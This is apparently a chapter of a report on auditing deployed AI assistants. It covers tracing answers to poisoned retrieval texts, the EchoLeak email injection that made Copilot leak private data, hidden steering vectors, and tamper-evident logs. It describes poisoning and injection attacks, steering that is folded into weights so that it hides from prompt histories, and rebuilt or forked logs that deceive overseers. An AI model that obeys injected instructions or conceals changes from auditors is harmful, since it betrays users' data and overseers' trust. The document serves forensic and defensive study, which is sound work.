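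In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) planted false texts in a database, collected the resulting wrong answers, and had the model explain which passages it had used. In trials with persuasive false claims, the explanations left out 17 to 33 per cent of the planted texts but seldom implicated texts that had not been planted. A source that the model names is therefore a good lead, but the list may be incomplete.

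Citations normally don't show passages that ranked just below the cut-off or that a filter removed. They can also differ each time the same question is asked, a problem that *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) addresses. The consumer group would need to ask each question many times before it could say the brochure had become a more common source.

### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

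Search steps can be more informative than citations. In July 2025, xAI's new model, Grok 4, displayed its searches while it worked on an answer. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. The screen showed Grok searching the web for Elon Musk's stance, then X for Musk's posts on the subject, before it answered "Israel". Willison could list all 10 web pages and 19 posts that the searches returned.

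Willison could connect the one-word answer to Musk only because xAI displayed the searches, but he couldn't tell which of the 29 results had influenced the answer, or whether any had. Another user who asked the same question saw Grok search for its own past statements and answer "Palestine".

The search steps also didn't show why the model had looked up Musk. Willison read the system prompt, which Grok repeated on request, and the instructions for the search tool. Neither mentioned Musk. When he asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, the model ran a broader set of searches and wrote a long comparison. His best guess was that the model associated itself with xAI, and xAI with its owner, and that nobody had intended the result.

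Four days later xAI gave much the same explanation. It said that Grok, when asked for an opinion, reasoned that it had none and looked for what xAI or Musk had said. To correct this, the company added a line to the system prompt telling Grok that its answers "must stem from your independent analysis". In this account, the slanted sources came from the model's own choice of search terms, not from a planted document or an altered index. An investigator who kept only the retrieved posts, and not the search terms, would have had trouble working that out.

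### EchoLeak and the missing explanation

Outsiders had much less evidence to examine in the case of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot can draw on a user's emails and files, and an email with hidden instructions could make it disclose private data without the user doing anything. Security researchers at Aim Labs reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2025, and a fix was in place by 11 June, according to Willison (2025).

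The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the entry. It describes the flaw in one sentence about command injection and information disclosure, and lists the affected version only as a dash. Copilot is a hosted service that Microsoft updates itself, so customers had nothing to install. But an overseer can't use the entry to identify the vulnerable version of the system, let alone rebuild it.

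Ezell and colleagues tried to explain the flaw from public information. They could tell that the software around the model had failed to block the malicious email and the outgoing data, but not why the model complied. It may have failed to distinguish the email's instructions from the user's, or distinguished them and obeyed the email anyway. To find out, they would want the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and its outputs. They would also want the change logs for Microsoft's defences, including the patch, to check whether it fixed the cause.

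The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports no evidence of malicious use of the vulnerability. How reassuring that is depends on whether anyone kept logs that would have shown such use.

### A document deleted after the incident

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) lists what an operator should save for each request, including the ranked passages with their identifiers, the passages that went into the prompt, the complete prompt and the answer. Cui and Liu also save each passage's position within the prompt. Recording both ranked and inserted passages is useful because software may retrieve ten passages but have room for only six.

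Suppose a customer gets a recommendation for the bank's fund on 3 June. The log shows that the second passage in the prompt came from document 412, the brochure. A week later a marketing employee deletes the brochure because a new edition is due. On 20 June the overseer asks the assistant the customer's question 100 times, and it recommends the fund in 24 replies. She can't tell whether the customer got the recommendation by chance or whether something in the deleted brochure made it more likely.

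If the bank has a snapshot of the index from 3 June, she can restore it and try again. The brochure returns to second place, and the assistant now recommends the fund in 62 of 100 replies. When she removes only the brochure passage from the prompt, the figure falls to 25, so the brochure made the recommendation far more likely.

The bank could also have kept something between a bare log and a full snapshot:

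| Kept from 3 June | What the overseer can do after the deletion |
| --- | --- |
| The document's number | Learn that document 412 supplied a passage |
| The number and a hash of the passage | Check whether a copy that someone produces has the same text |
| The passage itself, with the rest of the prompt | Read what the model received, and test the answer with and without it |
| A snapshot of the index | Repeat the search, see what ranked lower, and find other questions that brought up the brochure |

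The text can't be recovered from a hash, so a hash helps only if a copy of the text survives. The bank could store each version of a passage once and put only its hash in each request's log, which would save a lot of space. A snapshot is incomplete without the embedding model, ranking code and filter settings from the same date. Since the bank writes these records, the overseer needs some assurance that nobody has edited them.

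Logs often contain too little detail even when an operator has kept them. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) works through a case in GPT-Researcher, an open-source program that writes research reports. A report contained false information, and the log included the plan, the links to web pages and the requests to the model. These records were enough to rule out an invented answer and manipulated web pages, so the remaining explanation was a poisoned file in the knowledge base. But the log didn't name the file, and the knowledge base could contain hundreds of them.

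Cai and colleagues then searched the source code, where 1,518 function calls could have brought in the false text. Checking them by hand would have taken hours. Their tool narrowed the candidates to one call in each of eight test incidents. If the program had logged that call's inputs, the investigator would have the name of the file. Otherwise, she would know only where to add logging before the next incident.

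Live web pages leave a worse trail because the bank doesn't control them. A rival's charges page could change an hour after the software reads it. A public web archive might have a version from the same week, but the site may have shown something different to the bank's server. The reliable solution is for the bank to save the fetched text with the address and the time. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers retain the data their tools retrieve, but also note that companies delete logs on a schedule. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Under that rule, the text behind an answer on 3 June would be deleted by early July unless someone had raised a concern.

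### Tracing a bad answer to its source

With a preserved database and a known bad answer, an investigator can search for the text responsible. Researchers have mostly studied this problem for poisoning attacks, in which someone plants texts to make an assistant give a chosen false answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues built a method called RAGForensics for the purpose. It needs the customer's question, the bad answer, full access to the database, and the ability to query the search system and a language model. It doesn't need the weights of either. The steps are:

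1. Retrieve the top five passages for the question.
2. Show a language model the question, the bad answer and one passage at a time. Ask whether the passage tries to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is correct.
3. Remove every passage that gets a "yes", and search again.
4. Stop when five passages have got a "no".

The researchers tested RAGForensics on three collections of questions: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. The accompanying databases hold between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts, mostly from Wikipedia or web pages. The researchers used three attacks, planted five texts for each question, and collected 50 bad answers for each combination of attack and dataset. RAGForensics missed at most 3.2 per cent of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7 per cent of harmless ones.

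These results didn't hold up against other attacks. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included several of the same researchers, tested RAGForensics on Phantom, an attack that makes the assistant refuse to answer. RAGForensics missed 79 per cent of the planted texts on Natural Questions and 87 per cent on HotpotQA. The team thinks instructions inside the planted texts misled the model doing the judging.

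Their replacement, RAGOrigin, relies less on a model's verdict. It ranks the database by similarity to the question and takes the texts in groups of five. For each group, it has the assistant answer the question from those five texts alone and checks whether the bad answer comes back. It stops once half the groups it has tried no longer reproduce the answer, which usually leaves a few dozen texts. Each of these gets three scores:

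- how similar its embedding is to that of the question
- how probable a small language model finds the question after reading the text
- how probable the same model finds the bad answer after reading the text and the question

The method converts each score into standard deviations above or below the average, then takes the mean of the three. A text that is 0.9 standard deviations above average on the first score, 0.6 on the second and 2.1 on the third gets (0.9 + 0.6 + 2.1) / 3 = 1.2. A standard clustering program splits the texts into two groups by this number, and the method identifies the group with the higher average as responsible.

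Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on seven datasets and against 15 attacks. One dataset contained 16.7 million texts, and another had open-ended questions. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3 per cent of legitimate texts and missed almost none of the planted ones in the nine main attacks. It took about two seconds per question on a machine with eight graphics processors. ContextCite, a more general method for finding which parts of the input support an answer, missed between 24 and 36 per cent of the planted texts on Natural Questions.

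RAGOrigin still worked after the researchers added ten relevant texts per question to the database, and after they removed the texts with the correct answers. They didn't test it after deleting the text that caused the bad answer. In that case, the clustering step would still split the remaining texts into two groups, so the method might wrongly identify harmless documents as the cause. It also assumes that customers report answers honestly. Someone who reported a good answer as bad could get a good document removed, and the researchers recommend that a person check the results.

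These methods fit the bank's case imperfectly, because its brochure may be accurate and recommending the fund isn't a factual error. RAGForensics checks whether a passage encourages the reported answer, so it could flag any accurate factsheet that is favourable to the fund. Flagging a document would help show where the recommendation came from, but someone would still have to decide whether the document belonged in the index.

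Cui and Liu's method, RAGCharacter, can work without the old database because it uses only the passages in the saved prompt. It blanks out one passage at a time, runs the model again and checks whether the bad answer disappears. Then it does the same with sentences and phrases. In their example, a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia when its prompt includes three passages, one of which contains that false claim. The method finds the passage, then the sentence, then a few words within it. If a recommendation appears in only some replies, the overseer would need to repeat each run many times, as with the 62 and 25 replies above.

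### Who moved the brochure up the rankings?

The consumer group can ask the bank's assistant for its sources and save what it gets. If the brochure appears under many answers in June but hardly any in March, retrieval is a likely explanation for the change in behaviour. But the group can make that comparison only if it saved the sources in March, and it still can't see the April change to the ranking rule.

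Suppose the bank gives an auditor its index and search code as well as the model files, along with the March versions, and she finds that the brochure has been in the index since January. She runs the 100 savings questions with each combination:

| | March ranking rule | June ranking rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the brochure | 19 | 21 |
| With the brochure | 20 | 44 |

Each figure is the number of answers that recommend the bank's fund. Neither the brochure nor the new rule has much effect alone. If she had tested only the June system, she would have seen the figure fall from 44 to 21 when she removed the brochure, and might have blamed the employee who uploaded it.

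An investigator with the bank's records can find out who made each change. The marketing employee uploaded the brochure in January as part of a routine update. The engineer's April ticket was a request to rank the bank's products higher in search results on its website, which uses the same index as the assistant. The records show who made these two approved changes, but they don't identify anyone who decided that the assistant should favour the fund.

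## Activations: changes made during computation that vanish afterwards

Suppose the bank's weights, system prompt and document index are the same in June as in March, but the assistant recommends the bank's fund more than twice as often in June. The serving code may be adding a steering vector to the activations, which leaves all those files unchanged. The server normally discards the altered activations soon after it finishes the reply, so an overseer who arrives a week later has to look for the vector and the code that applied it.

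### From contrasting examples to a vector

A steering vector is the difference between a model's average activations, at a chosen layer, on two contrasting sets of texts. Real activations are lists of thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses three:

| | 1st number | 2nd number | 3rd number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average for replies recommending the bank's fund | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
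| Average for replies recommending a rival's fund | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Steering vector, *v* | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Activations while answering a customer, *h* | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Steered activations, *h* + α*v*, with α = 3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The later layers compute from the steered list, so the change carries through to the probabilities of the next token.

*EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that can limit a steering vector to certain layers, positions or tokens, and apply several vectors at once. In one demonstration, a vector makes a model give Paris as the capital of the UK. In another, a model steered towards happiness responds to someone whose dog has died by calling the loss "a very special and joyful occasion".

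Replies like that may make an overseer suspicious, but they don't point to steering in particular. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared steering vectors with LoRA and direct weight changes. With all three, pushing the model harder towards a concept eventually made it worse at producing coherent, relevant text, and the curves had similar shapes.

### The steering configuration as a record

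An operator could in principle save the activations. A hypothetical model with 80 layers, each passing on 8,192 two-byte numbers per token, would produce 80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB, per token. A 2,000-token conversation would take up about 2.6 GB, and 10,000 such conversations a day would take up about 26 TB a day. Saving the steering vector would take only 8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes, or about 16 KB.

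Saving a sample is more realistic. According to DMI's *Beyond Hidden States*, the popular open-source serving program vLLM can now write the activations of selected layers to files, along with the tokens. The feature is presented as a way to train draft models, which are small models that speed up a larger one by guessing its next few tokens. Operators have to switch it on, and most have no reason to do so for an auditor.

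The practical record is therefore the steering configuration. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, describe a plug-in from IBM that adds steering to vLLM. Its configuration file gives the steering method, the strength, the layers and the path to the vector. A caller can override these settings for a single request, so the file might give a strength of zero while some customers get a strength of six. For this reason, the bank would need to log the values it actually used for each request:

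```
time: 3 June, 14:02:11
vector: warm_tone_v2, SHA-256 9f3c...
method: addition
layer: 40
strength: 6
condition: question is about investing (met)
serving code: version 4b71e0
```

The log needs the hash because someone could replace the file without changing its name. It needs the method because not all steering is simple addition. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) mentions variants that preserve the size of the activations or remove a direction from them. The log needs the code version because the code probably contains the rule for which questions count as investing. If the bank uses several vectors, the log should list them all and record how the software combines them.

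The name "warm_tone_v2" is weak evidence of what the vector does. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared a vector meant to make a model less sycophantic with 320 random directions, scaled so that each disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by about the same amount. None had as large an effect as the vector. They then built 320 more directions from the vector's own example pairs, after randomly swapping which member of each pair counted as positive. Four of these had a larger effect than the real vector, so it failed the strict test they had set in advance. But all four pointed in nearly the same direction as the original, so the failure doesn't show that the label was wrong. An overseer should test a vector's effect herself and ask for the examples used to build it, which are better evidence of its purpose than the vector's numbers are. Luo and colleagues also recorded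 a hash of every vector before they looked at any test results, which makes a later substitution easy to detect.

Code that adjusts the token probabilities after the last layer needs a similar record. In Camargo's version, the size of each adjustment can depend on information about the customer, so the bank would have to keep the function that calculates it, the strength and the customer data it used. Otherwise an investigator couldn't work out why two customers who asked the same question got different probabilities.

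### How far companies use steering

There is little public evidence of steering in commercial products. The interpretability company Goodfire launched Ember, a hosted steering service, and named as users Rakuten and two organisations that test AI systems, Apollo Research and Haize Labs. Goodfire has deprecated its demonstration interface and API, according to a February 2026 notice at the top of its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*.

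Anthropic listed steering vectors among the possible methods for its undisclosed limit on Claude Fable 5, and withdrew the limit after complaints. A leading developer was therefore prepared to use steering vectors on a public model without telling users, but the list doesn't establish whether it did.

Part of the explanation may be practical. Engineers can steer only models whose internals they can access, and for years the best models were available only through an API. The software engineer Goedecke argues in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again* that the model is good enough to make steering worth trying locally. DwarfStar 4, a program built to run the model, includes steering. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that two open-source steering libraries did not yet support large models split across several processors.

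Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to steering. In EasySteer's tests of a small model handling many long requests at once, steering one layer reduced tokens per second by about 4 per cent, and applying three vectors to every layer reduced them by about 9 per cent. A customer would have trouble telling such a slowdown from a busy server. The lack of known cases is also less reassuring for steering than it would be for hidden prompts, which users can sometimes extract.

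### Asking the model whether someone is steering it

A model can sometimes report that someone has altered its activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added vectors for known concepts to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asked the models about their internal states. The models sometimes detected the added concept and named it correctly.

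*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats the experiment on open-weight models. The researchers told each model that they might inject a thought, then asked whether it detected one. At one fairly low strength, Gemma 3 27B reported 10.8 per cent of the injections and never raised a false alarm. After the researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests, it reported 63.8 per cent, with false alarms in 7.3 per cent of clean trials. When they asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, without hinting at injections, it detected fewer of them and raised more false alarms.

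Some of these detections may not be real. A vector that makes the model more likely to say "yes" to anything would also make it say "yes" to this question. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports that Hahami and colleagues found this bias partly explains the results of simple yes-or-no tests. It probably isn't the whole explanation. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested pairs of opposite vectors. If detection depended only on a push towards "yes", at most one vector in each pair could trigger it. But for concepts the model detected easily, both vectors triggered detection in 23.3 per cent of pairs.

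An overseer may not learn much even when a model correctly reports an injection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open-weight models can detect that something was injected into their activations without being able to identify it. The models tend to guess common, concrete things such as an apple.

Training makes models much better at detecting vectors injected into their activations. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report these injections and tested them on 121 concepts left out of the training. Before training, the models detected between 0 and 8.1 per cent of the injections. Afterwards, the best detected 95.5 per cent and named the concept in 71.2 per cent of cases, while the weakest detected 43.3 per cent. None of the trained models reported an injection on clean inputs.

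To explain why a model could learn this, Rivera and Africa treat detection as picking out a signal from noise:

SNR = α√(*v*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*)

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, and Σ describes how much the activations normally vary in each direction. If *v* points along a direction that varies independently of the others, with standard deviation σ, the formula reduces to α times the length of *v*, divided by σ. An injection of a given size is therefore easier to detect in a direction where the activations normally vary less. Suppose α is 2 and *v* has length 3. If σ is 6, the SNR is 1, and an ideal detector with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would catch about 9 per cent of injections. If σ is 1, the SNR is 6, and the detector would catch nearly all of them.

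The calculation assumes that the variation follows a bell curve and that the detector knows which vector to look for. It predicts that detection will rise steeply with strength, and in Gemma 2 9B it did, from 0 per cent at a strength of 0.5 to 56 per cent at 1 and 94 per cent at 2.

The trained models have three drawbacks as detectors:

- They mostly miss unfamiliar vectors. Rivera and Africa trained them on vectors made by averaging and subtracting. In tests on Gemma 2 9B with vectors of the same size made by other methods, detection stayed high when the vectors pointed in similar directions. It fell to between 1 and 9 per cent for three methods whose vectors pointed elsewhere.
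- They can lose general ability. Gemma's score on the MMLU benchmark fell from 73.9 to 51.1 per cent, and its score on school mathematics from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent. Reducing the adapter's strength by a tenth kept detection intact but recovered only part of the loss.
- They are easier to steer. Vectors pushing towards wrong answers succeeded 39.6 per cent of the time on the trained Gemma, compared with 14.1 per cent on the original.

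The overseer can't train the bank's live assistant to detect steering unless the bank agrees to replace it with the trained version. And if the serving code adds the steering vector only to questions about investing, the vector might not be active when she asks the assistant about injected thoughts.

### Recomputing an answer with a trusted copy

An auditor who has the weights, the rendered prompt, the settings and the assistant's reply can run the bank's computation again without the vector. She feeds the reply to her copy of the model one token at a time and records the probability it gives to every possible next token. If the bank logged its own probabilities, she can compare them with hers.

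Camargo suggests measuring the gap by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. For example, when the assistant is about to name a fund, the bank's log shows probabilities of 0.45 for its own fund, 0.35 for the tracker and 0.20 for the bond fund, while the auditor's copy gives 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. The distance is (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1.

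The auditor's machine won't match the bank's exactly, so she needs to know how large a gap is normal. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a useful control for a steering experiment, a run with α set to zero, which measured any drift between the researchers' reference weights and the software that had produced the original replies. She could make the same comparison on questions about lost bank cards. If the distance is about 0.01 there and 0.25 on savings questions, different hardware is unlikely to explain the larger distance.

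This narrows the cause to something outside the files she has, but either a steering vector or an adjustment to the token probabilities could produce these numbers. If the bank gives her a vector, she can add it to her copy and check whether the distance on savings questions falls to about 0.01 as well.

If the suspected code is still running, she can get a more direct answer from saved activations. The bank would switch on vLLM's saving feature for a few test questions, and she would run the same text through her copy. If the vector is added at a single layer, the activations before that layer are the same on both machines, so the difference just after the addition should be α*v* at every steered token, apart from rounding. Fine-tuning would usually produce differences that vary from token to token, and an adjustment to the final probabilities wouldn't change the activations. The software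 has to save the activations after it adds the vector, or the files won't show the change.

### Moving a change from one mechanism to another

An operator can turn a steering method into a permanent change to the weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) does this with projection, a steering method that suppresses a behaviour by removing one direction from the activations. If *d* is a vector of length 1 in that direction, *d*ᵀ*h* measures how far the activations *h* extend along it, and the steered activations are *h* − *d*(*d*ᵀ*h*). For example, if *d* is (0.6, 0.8) and *h* is (5, 0), *d*ᵀ*h* is 3 and the steered activations are (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4), which have nothing left along *d*.

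Suppose a weight matrix *W* produces *h* from an earlier list *z*, so that *h* = *Wz*. Substituting this into the formula gives (*W* − *dd*ᵀ*W*)*z*. The operator can replace *W* with *W* − *dd*ᵀ*W* once, do the same for the other matrices that feed into these activations, and delete the steering code. The behaviour stays the same, but the change is now stored in a file with a new hash.

The edit can also outlast the behaviour it produces. Glass and colleagues used this method to cut five models' average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90 to 6 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning then raised the rate to 61 per cent, but across all their experiments, further training reversed less than 1 per cent of the edit itself. An auditor with the original weights might still find the edit in a model that has largely gone back to refusing.

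The papers appear to disagree about whether an operator can do the same with a constant vector, as in *h* + α*v*. Glass and colleagues write that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights". Xu, Wu and colleagues treat a steering vector as a change to a bias, a fixed list of numbers that some layers add after multiplying by *W*. In their account, *Wz* + *b* + α*v* is the same as *Wz* + (*b* + α*v*), so the operator only has to replace *b* with *b* + α*v*.

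Both are right, but about different parts of the model. If the layer has a bias, the bias can absorb the vector exactly. A matrix alone can't, because doubling its input doubles its output, while a constant vector stays the same whatever the input. Many current models have no bias at the relevant point. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) met this problem with Google's Gemma 3 in *Transmuting prompts into weights*. They chose the matrix change that best approximated the desired shift on a set of example inputs.

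Even where a bias exists, moving the vector into it is exactly equivalent only if the vector applies to every token at a fixed strength. If the bank steers only the answers about investing, moving the vector into a bias would also change its answers about lost cards.

Mazzawi and colleagues mainly wanted to turn prompts into weights. Their method runs the model on the same examples with and without an instruction, measures how the activations differ at each layer, and adjusts the weights to reproduce the difference. With ten examples, a small Gemma model learned to rewrite toxic sentences without being told to. Toxicity fell from 90.5 to 6.2 per cent, about the same as with the written instruction. Facts were harder to transfer. After the researchers moved a list of 32 made-up entries from the prompt into the weights, the model recalled 91 per cent of them when the questions used familiar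 wording, but only 43 per cent when the questions were reworded.

Each conversion removes some evidence and creates other evidence:

| Conversion | What disappears | What appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projection into weights | The steering code and its settings | A new weight file with the same direction removed from many matrices |
| Constant vector into a bias | The steering code and its settings | A new weight file in which one bias has changed by α*v* |
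| Prompt into a steering vector | The instruction's text in the rendered prompt | A vector file and the code that adds it |
| Prompt into weights | The instruction's text in the rendered prompt | A new weight file that is hard to interpret |

Suppose the bank had moved the line "mention our own fund first" from the prompt into the weights in May. An overseer who read only the prompt's history would see the deletion and might conclude that the bank had fixed the problem. Camargo proposes a deployment manifest, a list of hashes for the weights, system prompt, retrieval, steering, token adjustments and sampling settings. With a manifest for each release, the overseer would see that the prompt and weights had changed together and know to compare the bank's answers before and after.

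### The vector that made the bank's assistant warmer

If the bank switches the vector off after the first complaints, the consumer group has only its saved answers from June.

An auditor with the weights, prompts and documents for both months runs the 100 savings questions on her own machine. The assistant recommends the bank's fund in 20 answers with the March files and 21 with the June files, but the consumer group counted 45 in June. Something she doesn't have must account for most of the difference. If the bank then gives her the June serving code and its vector, the count rises to 44, and setting α to zero brings it back to 21.

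An investigator with the bank's records finds that an engineer deployed "warm_tone_v2" on 19 May to make the assistant sound friendlier when customers asked about investing. The engineer had built the vector by comparing the warmest and coldest replies in transcripts of the bank's advisers. The warmest advisers also recommended the bank's fund most often, so the vector captured both habits. The investigator can check this account by recalculating the vector from the saved transcripts and comparing it with the deployed file.

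If the bank has overwritten the June code and kept no configuration log, the auditor can't use her files to explain the 24 recommendations. She can't tell whether they came from a steering vector, an adjustment to the token probabilities or a document the bank forgot to hand over.

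## Logs and proofs that an investigator can rely on

If the bank had saved about ten kilobytes with each June answer and kept the files each entry referred to, the auditor could have rebuilt the June system and found out where the 24 extra recommendations came from. Standard logging products save less. An investigator who gets a full record must also decide how far to trust it, because the bank wrote it.

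### The minimum record for one answer

| What to save | Example | What the investigator can't tell without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time and request number | 3 June, 14:02:11, request 88213 | Which entry matches the customer's complaint |
| Hashes of the weights and any adapters | 7c1e..., no adapter | Which checkpoint answered |
| Version of the serving code | 4b71e0 | Which rules chose the model, the passages and the steering |
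| Sampling settings and random seed | Temperature 0.7, seed 5512 | Whether another run should give the same words |
| Full rendered input | System prompt, campaign note, passages, question | What the model received |
| Retrieved passages | Document 412, passage 2, with hash, score and index version | Where each passage came from and how it ranked |
| Steering configuration | Vector 9f3c..., layer 40, strength 6 | Whether the code altered the activations |
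| Output | The assistant's reply | What the assistant told the customer |

Ezell and colleagues would keep more than this, including any reasoning the model writes before it answers and the inputs and outputs of every filter or second model in the system.

Storage costs are a poor reason not to keep this record. Text takes up most of the space in each conversation's entry. At about four characters per token, a 2,000-token conversation comes to 8 KB, so 10,000 conversations a day come to about 80 MB, or 29 GB a year. The bank needs only one copy of each large file. A model with eight billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 GB, so even a new checkpoint every month would add only 192 GB a year.

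A bank that rents its model can't fill in the row for weights, because only the provider can hash them.

### What current products log

Microsoft logs each use of its Copilot assistants automatically for organisations that have auditing switched on. An entry records the user, the time, the application, the plug-ins, and the files that Copilot opened. It has fields for the model's name and version, but none for the system prompt, the sampling settings or a hash of the weights. It identifies each prompt and reply by a number and leaves out the text, which Microsoft makes available through a separate tool. The model fields may not help much, since one of the two sample entries in Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* leaves the model details blank and the other gives only the name "DEEP_LEO".

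Developers who build their own assistants often follow a shared format. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out common names for the details of a request to a model, such as temperature and seed. It also has fields for messages and system instructions, but developers have to opt in to them because the text may contain personal information. Another field holds retrieved documents, with their identifiers and scores.

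Amazon's Bedrock service, which rents out models from several companies, can log each request and reply in full. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, this logging is off by default and doesn't cover calls made through some of the service's addresses.

| | Weights | System prompt | Retrieval | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Copilot audit entry | Model name and version, sometimes blank | Nothing | Files opened, but not the passages used | Nothing |
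| OpenTelemetry format | Model name | Full text, if the developer opts in | Document identifiers and scores | No field |
| AWS Bedrock log | Model identifier | Whatever the customer's software sent, if logging is on | Passages included in the request | No field |

None of the three has a field for a steering vector. All of them identify the weights by a label, which can stay the same when the weights change, as "gpt-4o" did. Companies can add their own fields, but an investigator can't count on finding them.

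OpenAI has offered its business customers "immutable" log files since December 2025, according to its *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024, since updated). An overseer who doesn't want to take a company's word for that needs a way to check whether anyone has edited a log.

### Making later edits visible

The usual method starts with a hash chain:

1. The software writes the first log entry and calculates its hash.
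2. It copies that hash into the second entry, then hashes the second entry, including the copied hash.
3. It continues in this way, so each hash depends on every entry before it.

If an employee later changes the steering strength in entry 500 from 6 to 0, the entry's hash will no longer match the copy in entry 501.

The employee can get around this by recalculating every hash from entry 500 onwards. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that its logging library recorded about 44,600 chained events a second on one processor core. That was 93 times slower than appending the events to a plain list, but far faster than a language model can answer questions. At that speed, someone could rebuild a chain of a million entries in about 22 seconds. The chain therefore protects old entries only if somebody outside the bank holds a later hash.

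The bank could send its regulator the latest hash every evening. But to check the entry for 3 June against it, the regulator would need all the entries since then, which contain other customers' data. A tree of hashes, usually called a Merkle tree, avoids this. With eight entries, A to H, the software hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get AB, CD, EF and GH. It hashes those in pairs to get ABCD and EFGH, then hashes these two together to get a single top hash, or root.

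To show that C is in the log, the bank gives the regulator entry C and the hashes D, AB and EFGH. The regulator hashes C, combines the result with D to get CD, combines that with AB to get ABCD, and combines that with EFGH. If the result matches the root the regulator already holds, nobody has changed C since the bank sent that root. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 entries is twenty doublings of a single entry, so its proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

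*Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) traces these techniques to 1991 work on time-stamping and describes a version that handles more than 130,000 log entries a second using under 5 MB of memory.

### Audit logs designed for AI systems

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) measured what each of these layers adds. The software records the actions of AI agents, which are models that use tools such as databases and command lines. For every action it saves eight items, including the model's proposed action, any human approval, the command that ran and the sources the model had read. The full system added about 48 millionths of a second per event, and each entry took up 512 bytes, compared with 272 for an ordinary log.

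They then tampered with logs of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone revealed nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed changes to the final entry because no later entry contained its hash. Adding the tree made those changes detectable. Neither layer could detect a fork, in which an operator keeps two complete logs and shows a different one to each overseer, because each log is consistent on its own. The test caught forks only when the system had published its roots on a public blockchain, where everyone sees the same root.

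With batches of 100 events, lodging the roots for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Someone who controls the machine can rewrite a batch until its root is lodged, which leaves a gap of 100 seconds at one event a second. The bank probably doesn't need a blockchain, because it and the consumer group could both accept the regulator as the holder of the roots. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a time-stamping service or a public log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on one in advance.

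The eight fields are more useful for investigating an agent that deletes a database than an assistant that favours a fund. They include hashes of the agent's program and of the documents it read, but not of the model's weights, and the recorder doesn't capture what happens inside the model. If the bank swapped its checkpoint or added a steering vector on a separate model server, the log might look the same.

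*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) covers more of a system's history. Its audit trail runs from the training data through fine-tuning and deployment to incidents, and it records each approval or waiver as a separate entry with an owner and a reason. In one example, a bank's mortgage assistant suggested an unsuitable product, and investigators could look up which fine-tuned version was live, which prompt template it used and who had approved the release. That would help a great deal with attribution, which technical logs often leave out.

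Ojewale and colleagues' list of settings to record at deployment includes prompt templates, retrieval and feature flags, but not steering vectors. They describe their software's overhead as modest and give no measurements, although results from similar systems make this plausible. The software keeps its chain in a single file that starts from a fixed value, so anyone who can write to the file can rebuild the whole chain. Ojewale and colleagues mention outside time-stamping as something an organisation could add, but it would be essential at the bank.

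*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, September 2026) proposes a logging architecture but does not build or test it. The paper is most useful on details that can undermine a log in a dispute. For example, {"strength": 6} and {"strength": 6.0} mean the same thing but have different hashes, so an honest bank that exports its log in a slightly different format could appear to have altered it. Brömme's design therefore converts every event to one standard form before hashing it. The paper also points out that a lodged hash proves only that an entry existed by the date of lodging. If the bank lodged an entry's hash on 20 June, it could have written the entry on 3 June or on the morning of the 20th.

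### False and missing entries

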